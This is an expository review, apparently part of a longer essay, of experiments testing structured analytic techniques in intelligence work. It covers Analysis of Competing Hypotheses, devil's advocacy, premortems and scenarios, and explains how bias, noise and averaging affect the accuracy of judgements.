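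### Does ACH reduce confirmation bias?

Cheikes and colleagues tested the method using the April 1989 explosion in a gun turret on the battleship USS *Iowa*. The explosion killed sailors, and nobody has conclusively established its cause. The Navy considered three explanations: a crewman had rammed the powder bags in too hard, friction had caused a spark, or the gun captain had planted a device. The researchers sent 24 employees of a research corporation 60 items of evidence in four batches. The first two batches favoured the ramming and sabotage theories. The last two contained evidence against both, and the researchers judged that friction ended up with the best ratio of supporting to opposing evidence.

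Half the participants learned ACH from a tutorial and rated each item of evidence as they read it. The others read the evidence without a matrix and rated all of it at the end. After each batch of evidence, everyone divided 100 points among the three explanations.

After all 60 items, ramming still led friction in both groups, by 36 points to 32 with ACH and 43 to 29 without it. The researchers measured confirmation bias by correlating people's confidence in an explanation with how strongly they thought the next batch of items supported it. The correlation was 0.28 with ACH and 0.36 without, which is not a significant difference.

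A difference did appear when the researchers separated the twelve participants who had worked as intelligence analysts from the twelve who had not. Among the non-analysts, the correlation was 0.19 with ACH and 0.77 without, a statistically significant difference. Among the experienced analysts, it was 0.30 with ACH and 0.18 without, which is the opposite of the intended effect but not a significant difference. Later writers often cite the study, published in a journal in 2008 with Paul Lehner as first author, as evidence that ACH helps novices but not professionals.

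The result for non-analysts compares only seven people who used ACH with five who did not. The researchers had not planned the comparison, and describe the presence of twelve analysts as fortuitous. Their calculation also treated each person's nine readings (three explanations over three batches) as independent, so twelve people counted as 108 observations. The true uncertainty is larger than reported. Dhami and colleagues add that some people in the comparison group already knew ACH and may have used it, which could have hidden a benefit.

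The *Iowa* study is more informative about the form the bias took. Participants gave somewhat more weight to an item of evidence when it supported an explanation they already believed. They almost never read contrary evidence as supporting their view; only 14 of 984 ratings of relevant evidence had the opposite sign from the researchers' own. A clear standard for how strong an item of evidence is would remedy the uneven weighting, but ACH doesn't supply one.

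Robert Folker, an Air Force intelligence specialist, ran the earlier test that Cheikes and colleagues cited. He gave analysts two problems, each with fewer than 20 items of evidence. Cheikes and colleagues report that ACH helped the analysts find the correct answer to one problem but not to the other. But according to a summary by the Federation of American Scientists, Folker found significant advantages over less formal approaches and concluded that intelligence analysis would benefit from more structure. Success on one problem out of two justifies a larger experiment, but it only weakly supports a general recommendation.

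In a more recent test by Martha Whitesmith, published in 2019 and cited by Karvetski and Mandel, ACH reduced neither confirmation bias nor the effect of the order in which people receive evidence. Whitesmith tested the version of ACH that the Cabinet Office teaches to British intelligence staff, using a case adapted from real intelligence on Iraqi weapons. Suspicion of deception had the largest effect on how credible people found a piece of information. The experiment had less than a 50% chance of detecting a medium-sized benefit, so its result is stronger evidence against a large benefit from ACH than against a modest one.

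A criminal investigator may likewise settle on a suspect and then look only for evidence of guilt. *Test of the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses in Legal Decision-Making*, by Maegherman, Ask and colleagues, had 191 law students read about a case with one main suspect and choose six questions from a list of 24. Some had learned about ACH beforehand, and the rest had received general information about biases. Both groups chose more questions that could clear the suspect than incriminate him, and both thought him less likely to be guilty after seeing the answers. ACH made no difference to their ratings of guilt. Only about a third of the ACH group said they had used the matrix.

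As in the British trial, there was little bias for ACH to remove. The general information about biases may have made the comparison group more alert to them. If so, Maegherman and colleagues measured what ACH adds to a simple warning, which is still useful to know because a warning takes much less time than a matrix.

### Uncertain and overlapping evidence

Real intelligence rarely comes as exact percentages, so Karvetski and Mandel replaced them with the vaguer terms that analysts meet at work. They recruited 227 Canadian graduates online and asked them to decide, in six cases, whether a graffiti suspect was a gang member or a street artist. Each case had a background check that made one answer "likely" or "highly likely", and two informants graded on NATO's scale, which uses a letter for the source's reliability and a number for the information's credibility. A1 means that the informant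 is completely reliable and the information completely credible. F3 means that the information is possibly true but the informant's reliability cannot be judged.

One group worked through ACH on screen. They rated the credibility and relevance of each item, filled in the matrix, added up the inconsistency scores and then gave their probabilities. The other group gave their probabilities without these steps.

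These cases have no correct answer, so the researchers measured coherence. At the start, each participant had stated what probability terms such as "likely" and "A1" conveyed to them. The researchers used those numbers and Bayes' rule to calculate what each participant should conclude. Participants favoured the explanation that this calculation made more probable only 65% of the time. They also changed their minds too little in response to the evidence. Their two probabilities should have summed to 100%, but the average sum was between 113% and 121%, depending on the case. ACH made no significant difference to any of these results.

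ACH may have made people less consistent. The six cases formed three mirror-image pairs, so anyone who thought one suspect 70% likely to be a gang member should have thought his counterpart 70% likely to be a street artist. Participants missed this by an average of 22 points with ACH and 18 without. Researchers use "noise" for variation among judgements that should be the same, and "bias" for a shared error in one direction. The difference fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.051), so it is weak evidence that ACH adds noise, but better evidence against the common assumption that fixed steps make judgements more consistent. ACH adds a dozen or more ratings to a case with only three items of evidence, and each rating is another judgement that can vary.

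Karvetski and Mandel also found that ACH users gave weight to worthless evidence. A participant who thinks an informant is right half the time should give that informant's claim no weight. In the matrices, such claims had about 30% of the effect of claims that participants considered certain. An analyst who rates evidence this way might let three informants of unknown reliability cancel out one who is completely reliable. People without a matrix may do the same, but the researchers did not ask that group for ratings.

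Unlike the other tests, *Improving Probability Judgment in Intelligence Analysis* (Karvetski, Mandel and Irwin, 2020) had mock analysts judge the probabilities of three hypotheses both before and after using a technique, and had some of them use a method based on Bayes' rule instead of ACH. After using ACH, people's probabilities were less coherent than before, and they were not significantly more accurate than the comparison group's. Averages of several people's probabilities were less accurate after ACH than before.

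In the same experiment, ACH users tended to rate two perfectly correlated clues as if they were independent. The tendency was stronger when the researchers made the overlap more obvious, perhaps because people copied the ratings from one row to the next.

According to *Improving Probability Judgment in Intelligence Analysis*, the method based on Bayes' rule did not improve accuracy or deal with the correlated clues either. Repairing ACH with a sound formula, as some have proposed, would remove the errors that come from the scoring rule, but people would still have to supply the inputs and may supply bad ones.

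### Does the layout of the matrix help?

If the arithmetic is the weak part of ACH, perhaps analysts should keep only the table. In an experiment published in 2024, 161 staff and students at a British university evaluated two hypotheses using twelve items of evidence, each already marked as consistent or inconsistent. The researchers arranged the marks so that anyone who counted only supporting evidence would choose Hypothesis A, while anyone who considered the opposing evidence would choose Hypothesis B. Some participants saw the usual ACH table, with hypotheses as columns, some saw the same table with hypotheses as rows, and the rest read a paragraph about each hypothesis.

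Most people who saw hypotheses as rows chose B, while most who saw the ACH table or the paragraphs chose A. The standard ACH layout was no better than ordinary text at getting people to consider opposing evidence, and a table with the same contents but with hypotheses as rows was better than both. This may be because people read from left to right, so rows let them take in everything about one hypothesis before starting on the next. Heuer thought analysts should instead compare all the hypotheses on each item of evidence.

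This was a single problem given mostly to young students, and choosing B did not show whether people had weighed both sides or just counted the minuses. The layout did not affect whether they responded to changes in the sources' credibility. Still, swapping a table's rows and columns takes no extra work, so the experiment is worth repeating with analysts.

The same researchers gave the ACH table, without its rules, to 62 Dutch intelligence analysts and officer cadets. Two-thirds weighed the evidence on both sides, 19% relied on supporting evidence alone and 15% on opposing evidence alone. When the researchers changed the credibility of the sources, almost everyone who had weighed both sides changed their answer accordingly. Among those who had counted just the opposing evidence, as ACH prescribes, a third did so, though this group had only nine people.

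### Why two reviews reached opposite verdicts

In 2017 Stephen Coulthart reviewed the research on twelve core structured techniques. Mandel and colleagues quote the conclusion that ACH was "found to be effective and had a highly credible evidence base". But a 2024 critical review, which found seven articles describing six experiments, concluded that ACH as a whole does little or nothing to improve the quality of judgement and may even harm it, although parts of the method might help. The review advised intelligence organisations not to make ACH training or use compulsory.

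Much of the disagreement between the two reviews comes from when they were written. Of the six experiments in the later review, only the *Iowa* study had appeared when Coulthart wrote. The British trial, Whitesmith's experiment, and the studies using law students, graffiti cases and correlated clues all came later. In 2017, Coulthart had to rely on a few small studies, several of which lacked a suitable comparison group.

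The reviewers were also judging different outcomes. Mandel and colleagues point out that almost all the earlier studies measured confirmation bias or something similar, not the accuracy of people's probabilities. A technique can do well on the first measure and have no effect on the second, as happened with the usefulness ratings in the British trial. Even on bias, the early findings were mixed, so Mandel and colleagues are right that it was unwarranted to call the evidence base highly credible.

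The later review has its own weakness, since one of its authors had helped run three of the six experiments. Separate teams ran the other three. Two of those found no benefit, and the third found a benefit only among participants who weren't analysts. The conclusion that ACH has little or no benefit therefore doesn't depend on one group of critics, though the suggestion that it does harm relies on them more. The evidence of harm is strongest for coherence, which fell after ACH in the experiment with correlated clues and was lower with ACH in the British trial, though not significantly. No experiment has clearly shown that ACH makes individual analysts less accurate.

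### Were the tests fair?

Supporters of ACH object that analysts never meet problems as tidy as the Zuma detainee, where someone has supplied all the hypotheses and put an exact number on every fact. Both papers on the British trial reply that if ACH does not help with an easy problem, there is no reason to expect it to help with a hard one. This does not follow, because Heuer meant the matrix partly as an aid to memory, and the participants in the British trial had the whole problem in front of them on paper. The matrix could still be valuable for a longer problem, where there is more to remember.

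The better reply is that other researchers used messier problems and also found little benefit from ACH. The *Iowa* participants had 60 items of evidence, including conflicting expert testimony, and ACH did not help the experienced analysts among them. Whitesmith used a real intelligence case. Whitesmith's book chapter, *Predicting Serial Position Effects*, compares earlier experiments and finds no compelling evidence that confirmation bias or the order of evidence affects judgments about intelligence problems differently from judgments about other problems. The chapter does identify conditions that probably change the effect of order, such as how much information people receive and whether they have to recall it. Laboratory results may therefore transfer to intelligence work in general but not to every kind of task.

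One part of the objection stands. In Heuer's best example, the Indian nuclear test, the analysts' problem was that they had missed a hypothesis. Yet in nearly all of these experiments, the researchers supplied the hypotheses instead of asking participants to think of them. Dhami and colleagues describe one small exception, a study of 27 junior engineers. Those using ACH did not consistently produce more hypotheses than those using one of two other techniques. Neither of those techniques is mainly for testing hypotheses, and the study had no group working without a technique. There is therefore very little evidence on whether ACH's first step, generating hypotheses, works.

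The half-day course was also short, but it was the one the organisation gave its analysts, taught by its own trainers, so the trial is a fair test of the training the organisation provided. Participants in the other experiments often had less training. Those in the *Iowa* study got an emailed tutorial, and those who worked on the graffiti cases got a single slide followed by on-screen instructions. None of these studies shows how well ACH works for people who have used it for years. More teaching would not necessarily produce such people, because army intelligence officers in an earlier study that Dhami and colleagues cite resisted using ACH even after training and repeated instructions.

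Poor adherence to the method made the British trial an impure test of ACH, but it does not seem to explain the lack of benefit. Following the method properly probably would not have helped the analysts on the Zuma problem, because Heuer's scoring rule leaves three of the four tribes tied for first place. In the graffiti experiment, the software led every participant through each step and counted only ratings of inconsistency in the score, and ACH still brought no improvement.

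Much less is known about teams. Heuer thought that a matrix would help colleagues see where they disagreed. The one group experiment that Dhami and colleagues discuss involved nine teams of three students, all using a shared version of ACH. Confirmation bias appeared in every kind of team and was stronger where members had started out with similar views. Without a comparison group that didn't use ACH, the experiment can't show whether the matrix reduced the bias. The claim that ACH helps people work together is therefore neither supported nor refuted.

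The samples of real analysts are small, too. The British researchers stopped at 50 because the organisation changed its training. The two largest tests of the full method, with 191 law students and 227 graduates, included no professional analysts, but they make a large general benefit unlikely. In the graffiti cases, the two groups' agreement with Bayes' rule differed by about a tenth of the normal variation between people, which is too small to distinguish from chance.

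ACH may help some people and harm others even if its average effect is close to zero. Karvetski and Mandel suggest that ACH draws attention away from the problem and toward the steps, which would hurt the best analysts most and might help the weakest. The *Iowa* result fits that idea, since people who had never been analysts apparently improved. So does the British trial, where the training seems to have stopped some analysts from using base rates, which half of the untrained analysts already did well. To test this idea, researchers would need to measure how well people reason before they learn ACH, and then see who improves.

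## Do other analytic techniques do better?

Some do better, though mostly on outcomes other than accuracy. A 2023 review of three prominent techniques found experimental support for brainstorming and devil's advocacy but none for ACH. Stephen Coulthart, who thought well of ACH, also rated the evidence for brainstorming and devil's advocacy as moderate to strong in the thesis *Improving the Analysis of Foreign Affairs*. However, experimenters have mostly measured how many ideas people produce, how good their arguments are or how confident they feel, and seldom whether their judgements are right.

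### Devil's advocacy

The CIA managers who disliked having an official devil's advocate in 1974 doubted that anyone could use a dissent nobody believed, and the psychologist Charlan Nemeth later found some support for their doubts. Spirituality & Health's *how to make the best decisions* (2018) describes one of her experiments. Each participant considered a compensation case with three other people, whose arguments the researchers had scripted. Two agreed with the participant that the sum should be low. The third either agreed too or argued for a high sum, sometimes as a sincere opinion and sometimes because the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate. The dissenter made the same arguments either way. Participants then listed their thoughts about the case.

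People who had heard the devil's advocate mainly thought of further reasons for the view they already held. A second experiment in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) varied what the group knew about the advocate's real opinion, which was either unknown, the same as the assigned position, or the opposite. This time the measure was the number and quality of the solutions people proposed, and a sincere dissenter did better than all three kinds of advocate, even the one known to believe the assigned position.

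In the Behavioral Scientist interview *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth said that people can't really argue with someone who is pretending. Nemeth added that a single challenge to a unanimous majority frees others to think for themselves, even if the challenger is wrong.

The 2023 review is more favourable partly because it draws on management research, where experimenters compared devil's advocacy with expert advice or with seeking consensus. In *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, Stone, Sivitanides and Magro compared devil's advocacy with dialectical inquiry, in which people set a plan against a rival plan built on opposite assumptions. Among 25 groups given a complicated planning task, those with a devil's advocate produced better assumptions but took longer to finish. An assigned critic may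 well be better than none but worse than a sincere one, so an intelligence agency should look for someone who already disagrees before assigning a critic.

### Brainstorming

In brainstorming, a group collects as many ideas as it can and puts off criticising them. Five people will nearly always have more ideas than one, so a group of five should be compared with five people who work alone and then pool their lists, removing duplicates. Groups do worse on that comparison. *Premortem* (Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott, 2020) cites a 1991 meta-analysis, which combined the results of many experiments and found that groups produced fewer unique ideas than individuals. One likely reason is that only one person in a group can speak at a time, and the others may forget their ideas while they wait.

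Coulthart's literature review also found that working face to face reduces creativity, and an experiment in the same thesis with 21 graduate students of intelligence suggested the same. The evidence for brainstorming is therefore strongest when analysts write down their ideas alone before they meet. The ban on criticism is also doubtful. In an experiment in the United States and France, groups encouraged to debate and even criticise generally had more ideas than groups following the traditional rules.

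None of this shows that brainstorming makes analysts more accurate. It would if it added a true hypothesis that they would otherwise have missed. A longer list is more likely to include that hypothesis, but the analysts still have to recognise it.

### Scenarios

The best-known evidence against scenario work, in which analysts describe several possible futures, comes from Philip Tetlock's book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), which reports nearly 20 years of forecasts by political and economic experts. Collins's *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* describes one exercise on whether Canada would break up, conducted while Quebec was debating independence. When Tetlock asked the simple question, the experts' probabilities for the possible answers summed to 100%. He then split the outcomes into more detailed stories involving election results, a referendum, economic downturns and the level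 of acrimony, and the probabilities summed to 158% on average.

An expert might think there is a 30% chance that Quebec will leave Canada. If asked about six different routes to independence, the same expert may find each plausible enough to give it a 10% chance. The total is then 60%, double the original estimate, without any new evidence.

The scenario exercise most hurt the experts Tetlock called foxes, who draw on many small ideas and readily change their minds. Foxes normally forecast better than hedgehogs, who apply one big idea to everything. In the exercise, the foxes' probabilities summed to 209%. Even after they adjusted their numbers to sum to 100%, they were only as accurate as the hedgehogs. The open-mindedness that usually helped them seems to have made every scenario believable to them.

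According to Artner and colleagues, Heuer and Pherson reply that intelligence agencies use scenarios to describe several futures policymakers may have to deal with, not to predict. This is a fair defence of a report that gives no probabilities, and some scenario specialists think scenarios should never have any. But several of the scenario papers RAND read gave a most likely outcome. Under the official guidance on alternative analysis, analysts should also link each alternative to key assumptions, assess its probability, or do both. Tetlock's result applies to any report that identifies a likely future.

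Bloom, Codreanu and Fletcher (2025), in *Rationalizing Firm Forecasts*, tested scenarios on people who were certainly trying to predict. They paid American business owners to forecast their sales for the next three months, with a bonus for coming within 10% of the true figure. Only 18% of forecasts over the five-year survey were that close. In two rounds, which together drew about 2,500 responses, the researchers randomly assigned some owners to consider scenarios before forecasting. This had no measurable effect on over-optimism, overconfidence or the share of forecasts that earned the bonus. Forecasting a small firm's sales is very different from forecasting the future of Canada, and the owners spent only 10 to 12 minutes on each survey. Still, a randomised trial of this size would probably have detected a large benefit.

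In the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, some participants received less than an hour of training a year in scenario development. Collins, in *Better forecasting*, counts the project's training among the rare successes in teaching people to overcome their biases. The scenario course also taught participants to make their probabilities sum to 100%, which may have kept them from making the error in Tetlock's exercise.

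### Premortems

A premortem is a way to find the weaknesses in a plan before carrying it out. The psychologist Gary Klein popularised it in a 2007 article. The leader tells the team to imagine that the plan has failed spectacularly, and each member writes down every reason they can think of for the failure. The members then take turns reading out their reasons, and the leader uses the list to strengthen the plan.

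Klein wrote that imagining an event has already happened makes people 30% better at correctly identifying reasons for it. Collins, in *The premortem*, checked the 1989 experiment behind this figure and found that people had produced about 30% more reasons, but the experimenters had not assessed whether the reasons were good.

A later experiment by Gallop and others, which Collins also describes, came closer to measuring accuracy. Working in teams of four to six, 101 experienced programme managers and engineers had 45 minutes to find the risks in a plan to fit a new kind of fuse to a torpedo. The plan came from a real project, so the researchers knew which serious risks the original planners had missed. Teams using a premortem found more of those risks than teams using ordinary brainstorming. A panel of senior academics, judging the lists blind, also rated more of the premortem teams' risks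 as both creative and plausible.

This is among the best results for any structured technique, but the experiment involved only about 20 teams and one plan. Brainstorming is also a weak baseline. In Klein's version of the premortem, people write alone before anyone speaks, which improves brainstorming even without a premortem, so the experiment can't show how much of the benefit came from imagining failure.

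Most other tests have measured confidence. In one, 178 students assessed a lockdown plan for an H1N1 flu outbreak, and a premortem lowered their confidence in it about twice as much as listing pros and cons did. Keysor and colleagues found a similar drop among 53 students who evaluated a university's response to a security breach. In a second experiment, with 43 students, they found no significant difference between doing a premortem alone and in a group. Lower confidence improves people's judgement if they were too confident to begin with, as planners often are, but makes it worse if the plan was sound.

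Gandhi (2021), in *Problems with Premortems*, reports the largest set of tests, with 2,345 people who predicted basketball and fantasy football results, set health goals or solved anagrams. Premortems reduced overconfidence, especially compared with imagining success. But people also blamed their imagined failure more on things outside their control, such as the weather or bad luck, and they were no more likely to act to improve their results. A team leader who wants a better plan should probably ask specifically for causes the team could act on.

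### Key assumptions checks

Nobody seems to have published a controlled test of the key assumptions check, although it is among the techniques analysts use most. The case for it relies on examples. *Key Assumptions Check*, an online guide by mattdot, splits the police profile in the Washington sniper investigation into five assumptions: the sniper was male, white, acting alone, trained by the military and driving a white van. Three of the five were wrong, since the sniper was a Black man with an accomplice and a blue Chevrolet. The guide notes that more than 70,000 white vans were registered in the Washington suburbs, so even a correct sighting of one would have narrowed the search very little.

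The example shows what a good check would look like, but whoever wrote it already knew the answer. An investigator at the time might have listed the same five assumptions and kept them all. Researchers could test whether the check helps by giving analysts case files that each contain a hidden false assumption and counting how many they catch with and without the check.

Such an experiment would cost little compared with training thousands of analysts. At a National Academies workshop on evaluating intelligence methods, David Mandel, one of the researchers who later tested ACH, suggested why nobody had run one. When he explained to a military research board how to test whether methods work, he found that no one had ever suggested this to its members. They were used to paying for devices and techniques, and had not thought of paying for evaluations.

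### Does a more elaborate procedure help more?

Specialists in the US Air Force designed the Method for Defining Analytical Questions. The analyst breaks a question down into specific indicators and connects each one to a person, place or event before proposing an answer. Nelson, Maresca and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Efficacy of Structured Analytic Techniques (SATs) as a Support System*, tested it on 75 online workers, who read a short mystery story and named the culprit. Three of the story's four clues ruled out other suspects, and the fourth, which was the hardest to spot, incriminated the right one. A second group followed a simpler routine: state the problem, propose a solution, justify it, evaluate it and then answer. A third group just read the story and answered.

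| Procedure | Named the culprit | Spotted the incriminating clue | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air Force method | 6 of 25 | 1 of 25 | 21 minutes |
| Simpler routine | 15 of 25 | 11 of 25 | 15 minutes |
| No procedure | 6 of 25 | 1 of 25 | 11 minutes |

People using the Air Force method took nearly twice as long as people with no procedure and were no more accurate. Nelson and colleagues point out that users could repeat its steps for each clue, and that four of the five people who did so all four times got the right answer. But those five chose to do the extra work, and careful readers might have solved the mystery anyway. The result for the simpler routine is one of the few in which a structured technique clearly improved accuracy. It still comes from a single story written at a ten-year-old's reading level, so it needs repeating on other problems before anyone builds training around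 it.

The simpler routine may do better because it makes people propose an answer early and then look for reasons. That would conflict with the theory behind ACH, since Heuer warned analysts against starting with a favoured hypothesis.

In 2021 another team published a preregistered experiment on how strictly a procedure should control the order of work. Online participants with at least a bachelor's degree worked on invented intelligence problems. Some reasoned unaided, some followed a conventional technique with a set sequence of steps, and some used TRACE, a tool the researchers had designed that supports the same kind of thinking but lets people choose the order of their work. The TRACE users produced better reasoning than both other groups. The researchers judged the quality of the written reasoning rather than whether the conclusions were right, which is how Heuer had argued techniques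 should be judged.

### What RAND's reviewers saw in finished reports

The experiments mostly used students and online workers. Artner and colleagues instead read 63 real intelligence reports, 18 of which showed signs of a structured technique. They thought those 18 were more sophisticated than the rest. The 18 covered a wider range of possible outcomes, while the others tended to predict one outcome, usually that current trends would continue, and often left their assumptions unstated. The 18 were also somewhat better at separating assumptions from judgements and at setting out a logical argument. They were not obviously better at describing how reliable their sources were, which few reports in either group did consistently.

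Covering a wider range of outcomes helps a policymaker prepare for surprises, but it can't show that the analysts were more accurate. RAND's reviewers did not check whether any of the judgements had come true. Ten of the 18 reports used scenarios, which cover several outcomes by definition. A report that describes four futures is more likely to include the one that happens than a report that describes one, even if its writer knows less about the country.

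The comparison was also not an experiment, because analysts chose whether to use a technique. Every report that used one was about how events might develop, never about a factual question such as what weapons a country already has. Better analysts may have chosen the techniques, or broad questions about the future may invite more alternatives. The reviewers knew which reports used a technique when they judged quality. They acknowledged most of these limits and recommended a larger study, including controlled experiments with groups of analysts, but the agencies did not pay for a continuation.

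### Is accuracy the wrong test?

Many practitioners would say researchers have been measuring the wrong thing. In a 2009 talk, Heuer argued that accuracy is a poor standard for ACH and similar techniques, because what counts as accurate changes with circumstances and a probability is hard to prove wrong. If an analyst gives a coup a 30% chance and it happens, they may still have judged the evidence correctly. Heuer thought evaluators should look at the quality of the analysis instead.

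On this view, the main benefit is that other people can see the reasoning. According to *Notes on Structured Analytic Techniques for Intelligence Analysis*, Heuer and Pherson describe structured analysis as a way for colleagues to share, build on and criticise thinking that would otherwise stay private. They thought this mattered more as expertise became scattered across agencies and most reports needed input from several fields. Practitioners also value the techniques for giving them new ways to understand a problem and for leaving a record that lets others retrace a judgement. Artner and colleagues compare the analyst to a football scout, whose job is to help the coach beat the other team rather than to predict who will win.

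The argument is sound for single reports, but it is weaker as a reason not to test a technique for accuracy, because researchers can collect hundreds of judgements and check whether events given a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time. Accuracy also matters in the football comparison, since a coach needs the scout to be right about how the other team plays. If the techniques are mainly good for teamwork, insight and transparency, those benefits need evidence too.

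The evidence on teamwork is mixed. Groups produce fewer ideas when they brainstorm face to face, and RAND's researchers found little or no evidence on whether particular techniques help groups work together. The most promising study is *Improving analytic reasoning via crowdsourcing and structured analytic techniques*, which describes an online platform where groups of professional analysts drafted reports together using a new technique called Contending Analyses. The reports were better reasoned than those the analysts wrote with their organisations' usual methods. But the platform also introduced a new way of collaborating, so the study can't show how much the technique contributed.

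The torpedo experiment is the best evidence that these techniques improve insight, because the teams found dangers that real planners had overlooked. The 2021 experiment is also evidence of this, at least if better reasoning in writing is a sign of better understanding.

The techniques can help only if analysts use them. In Coulthart's survey of 80 analysts at one American agency, a third said they never did. Analysts who had been trained in the techniques, or who thought them valuable, were more likely to use them. Time pressure made no significant difference, although analysts often give lack of time as their reason for avoiding the techniques.

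The audit trail is easiest to check because it should be visible in the finished report, but RAND's reviewers found that it often wasn't. In their random sample of CIA and DIA papers, most papers with scenarios did not explain how the writers had developed them, so a reader could not tell whether the scenarios came from a structured method or from one expert's intuition. Most also lacked concrete signs that would show which scenario was coming true. When a report did lay out its full reasoning, the reviewers doubted that senior officials would have the time or inclination to follow it, and suggested that such papers might be more useful to other analysts.

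## What has reduced error in human judgement, and why?

The designers of structured techniques concentrated on bias, but errors also come from noise, the scatter in people's judgements. The methods with the best evidence mostly reduce noise, or correct a bias whose direction and size are already known.

### Bias, noise and the size of an error

Statisticians often measure inaccuracy by squaring each error and taking the average, so that one large miss counts for more than several small ones. The result splits exactly into two parts:

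mean squared error = bias² + noise²

Suppose the correct probability of an event is 50%, and half the analysts say 40% while the other half say 80%. Their average is 60%, so the bias is 10 points. Every analyst is 20 points from that average, so the noise is 20 points. The squared errors are 100 for the first half (10 × 10) and 900 for the second (30 × 30). They average 500, which equals the bias squared plus the noise squared (10² + 20²).

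| What the office does | Bias | Noise | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | 20 | 500 |
| Adopts a procedure that halves bias but adds 5 points of noise | 5 | 25 | 650 |
| Removes all bias | 0 | 20 | 400 |
| Averages four independent analysts | 10 | 10 | 200 |

A manager who checked only for bias would call the procedure in the second row a success, even though it made the judgements worse. Averaging does much better here because independent errors partly cancel. The noise in an average equals the noise of one judge divided by the square root of the number of judges, so four judges halve it. Averaging does not reduce bias, so the error cannot fall below 100 however many analysts are averaged. Averaging also helps less when the analysts have talked to each other. If they share half of the squared noise, averaging four of them lowers the error only to 350.

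An agency can measure noise by giving the same file to several analysts and comparing their answers. It does not need to know the right answer, which it often never learns. *Analysis of noise and bias errors in intelligence information systems* makes this point about military analysts who score the risk of intercepted signals from one to five. If their scores for the same signal vary widely, most of them must be wrong, whatever the right score is.

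### How a technique can make judgements worse

In *Restructuring Structured Analytic Techniques in Intelligence* (2018), Welton Chang, Elissabeth Berdini, David Mandel and Philip Tetlock made two objections to the techniques that follow from this arithmetic. The first is that most biases have an opposite, so a technique that counters one can push people into the other. In training, analysts are warned about overconfidence but hear little about underconfidence. The warning should help an analyst who gives a 90% probability to events that happen 70% of the time, but it will harm one who is already too cautious.

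Some analysts seem to be underconfident and others overconfident. Mandel and colleagues cite a 2014 study which found that strategic forecasts in Canadian intelligence were underconfident. Stastny and Lehner (2018), in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports and a prediction market*, found that American reports tended to be overconfident. Experienced analysts read the reports and estimated what probabilities the wording implied. Of 24 events that the reports seemed to rate between 60% and 80% likely, only eight happened. An agency therefore needs to find out how its own analysts err before it trains them to be more or less confident.

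The second objection is that vague steps add noise. Two analysts who would otherwise have agreed may reach different conclusions because they interpret a step differently, such as ACH's rating of consistency. Direct evidence for this is limited, since the extra noise among ACH users in the graffiti experiment fell just short of statistical significance. Still, the arithmetic shows why a procedure's supporters need to measure noise before they can say the procedure does no harm.

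Analysts add more noise when they put their conclusions into words. A 1951 estimate called a Soviet invasion of Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". When Sherman Kent, a founder of American intelligence analysis, asked the colleagues who had approved it what they had meant by the phrase, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. More than sixty years later, Stastny and Lehner had at least two readers' interpretations of the same report for 83 of their questions. On 22 of these, the interpretations differed by 50 percentage points or more.

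### Correcting and averaging the answers

Agencies can also improve judgements after analysts have made them. In the Zuma detainee problem, the four probabilities that each of the 50 British analysts gave usually summed to far more than 100%. Mandel and colleagues replaced each analyst's numbers with the closest set that summed to 100%. If an analyst gave 20%, 30%, 40% and 30%, which total 120%, the adjustment would take 5 points off each.

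This cut the average error by 35%, from 23 points to 15. Dividing each number by the analyst's total did slightly better, at 13 points. Both adjustments work because one can use the rules of probability to work out the direction and size of this bias before learning which tribe the man belongs to. Averaging the adjusted probabilities of all 50 analysts then brought the error down to 9 points, 61% below the original.

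These figures make the method look better than it is, because it also improves answers that contain no information. The same adjustment cut the error of randomly generated numbers from 33 points to 21, a similar proportion, and averaging many sets of random numbers reduced it further. The average of many random answers is close to 25% for each tribe, which is near the truth on this problem. An analyst who ignored the file and wrote 25% four times would have been off by 13.5 points, slightly less than the typical analyst after the first adjustment.

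The ranking of the tribes is a better test of whether averaging reveals real knowledge. As Mandel and colleagues averaged the judgements of larger groups of analysts, the ranking came steadily closer to the correct one. Averaging random numbers never improved their ranking. So the analysts knew something about which tribes were more likely, but noise in each analyst's judgements had hidden most of it.

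Averaging requires few people. Adding a second analyst significantly raised the chance of a smaller error, as did adding a third, but no single addition after that did. The researchers also tried giving more weight to analysts whose original numbers were more coherent. Someone who answered 50% for all four tribes would have counted for about 8% as much as someone whose numbers summed to 100%. This weighting worked slightly less well than a plain average. It had helped in an earlier study that used general knowledge questions, perhaps because coherent people there also knew more facts, whereas the British analysts all had the same facts in front of them.

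Intelligence organisations usually combine opinions in a different way. One analyst drafts a report, and then colleagues and a manager comment on it. The reviewers have seen the draft before they form a view, so their errors are no longer independent of the author's. To get the benefit of averaging, an organisation would have to collect a number from each person before anyone reads anyone else's. (Taking a majority vote among a language model's answers rests on the same idea, and also works less well if the answers share an error.)

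An agency can also reduce underconfidence by adjusting forecasts after its analysts make them. Once it has enough past forecasts to know that events its analysts call 70% likely happen 85% of the time, it can change new 70% forecasts to 85%. According to Mandel and colleagues, this adjustment would have removed much of the underconfidence in the Canadian forecasts. It works only if the agency records whether the forecast events happen and its analysts keep erring in the same direction.

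### Training that improved judgement

Bayes' rule is easier to apply to counts of people than to percentages. In an experiment published in 2015, Mandel taught 43 intelligence analysts to draw a tree that divides an imagined population into groups and shows how many people in each group fit the evidence. The calculation about the 850 Zimban speakers in Zuma works the same way. After this brief lesson, the analysts' probabilities agreed better with Bayes' rule and came closer to summing to 100%.

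Before the lesson, these analysts had given two opposite possibilities probabilities that summed to less than 100%, the reverse of the error in the four-tribe problem. A general instruction to lower their estimates would have made their answers worse. The experiment compared the analysts with their own earlier answers, so practice may explain some of the gain. It also tested them immediately, so it's unclear how long the improvement lasted. The analysts were given the numbers, which they would seldom have in real cases.

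The largest body of evidence on training comes from the Good Judgment Project, which won a four-year forecasting tournament sponsored by the US intelligence community. Thousands of volunteers estimated probabilities for questions such as who would be inaugurated as president of Russia in 2012. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* reports over a million forecasts about more than 500 events.

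The organisers measured accuracy with the Brier score, a version of mean squared error for probability forecasts. In its simplest form, it is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not.

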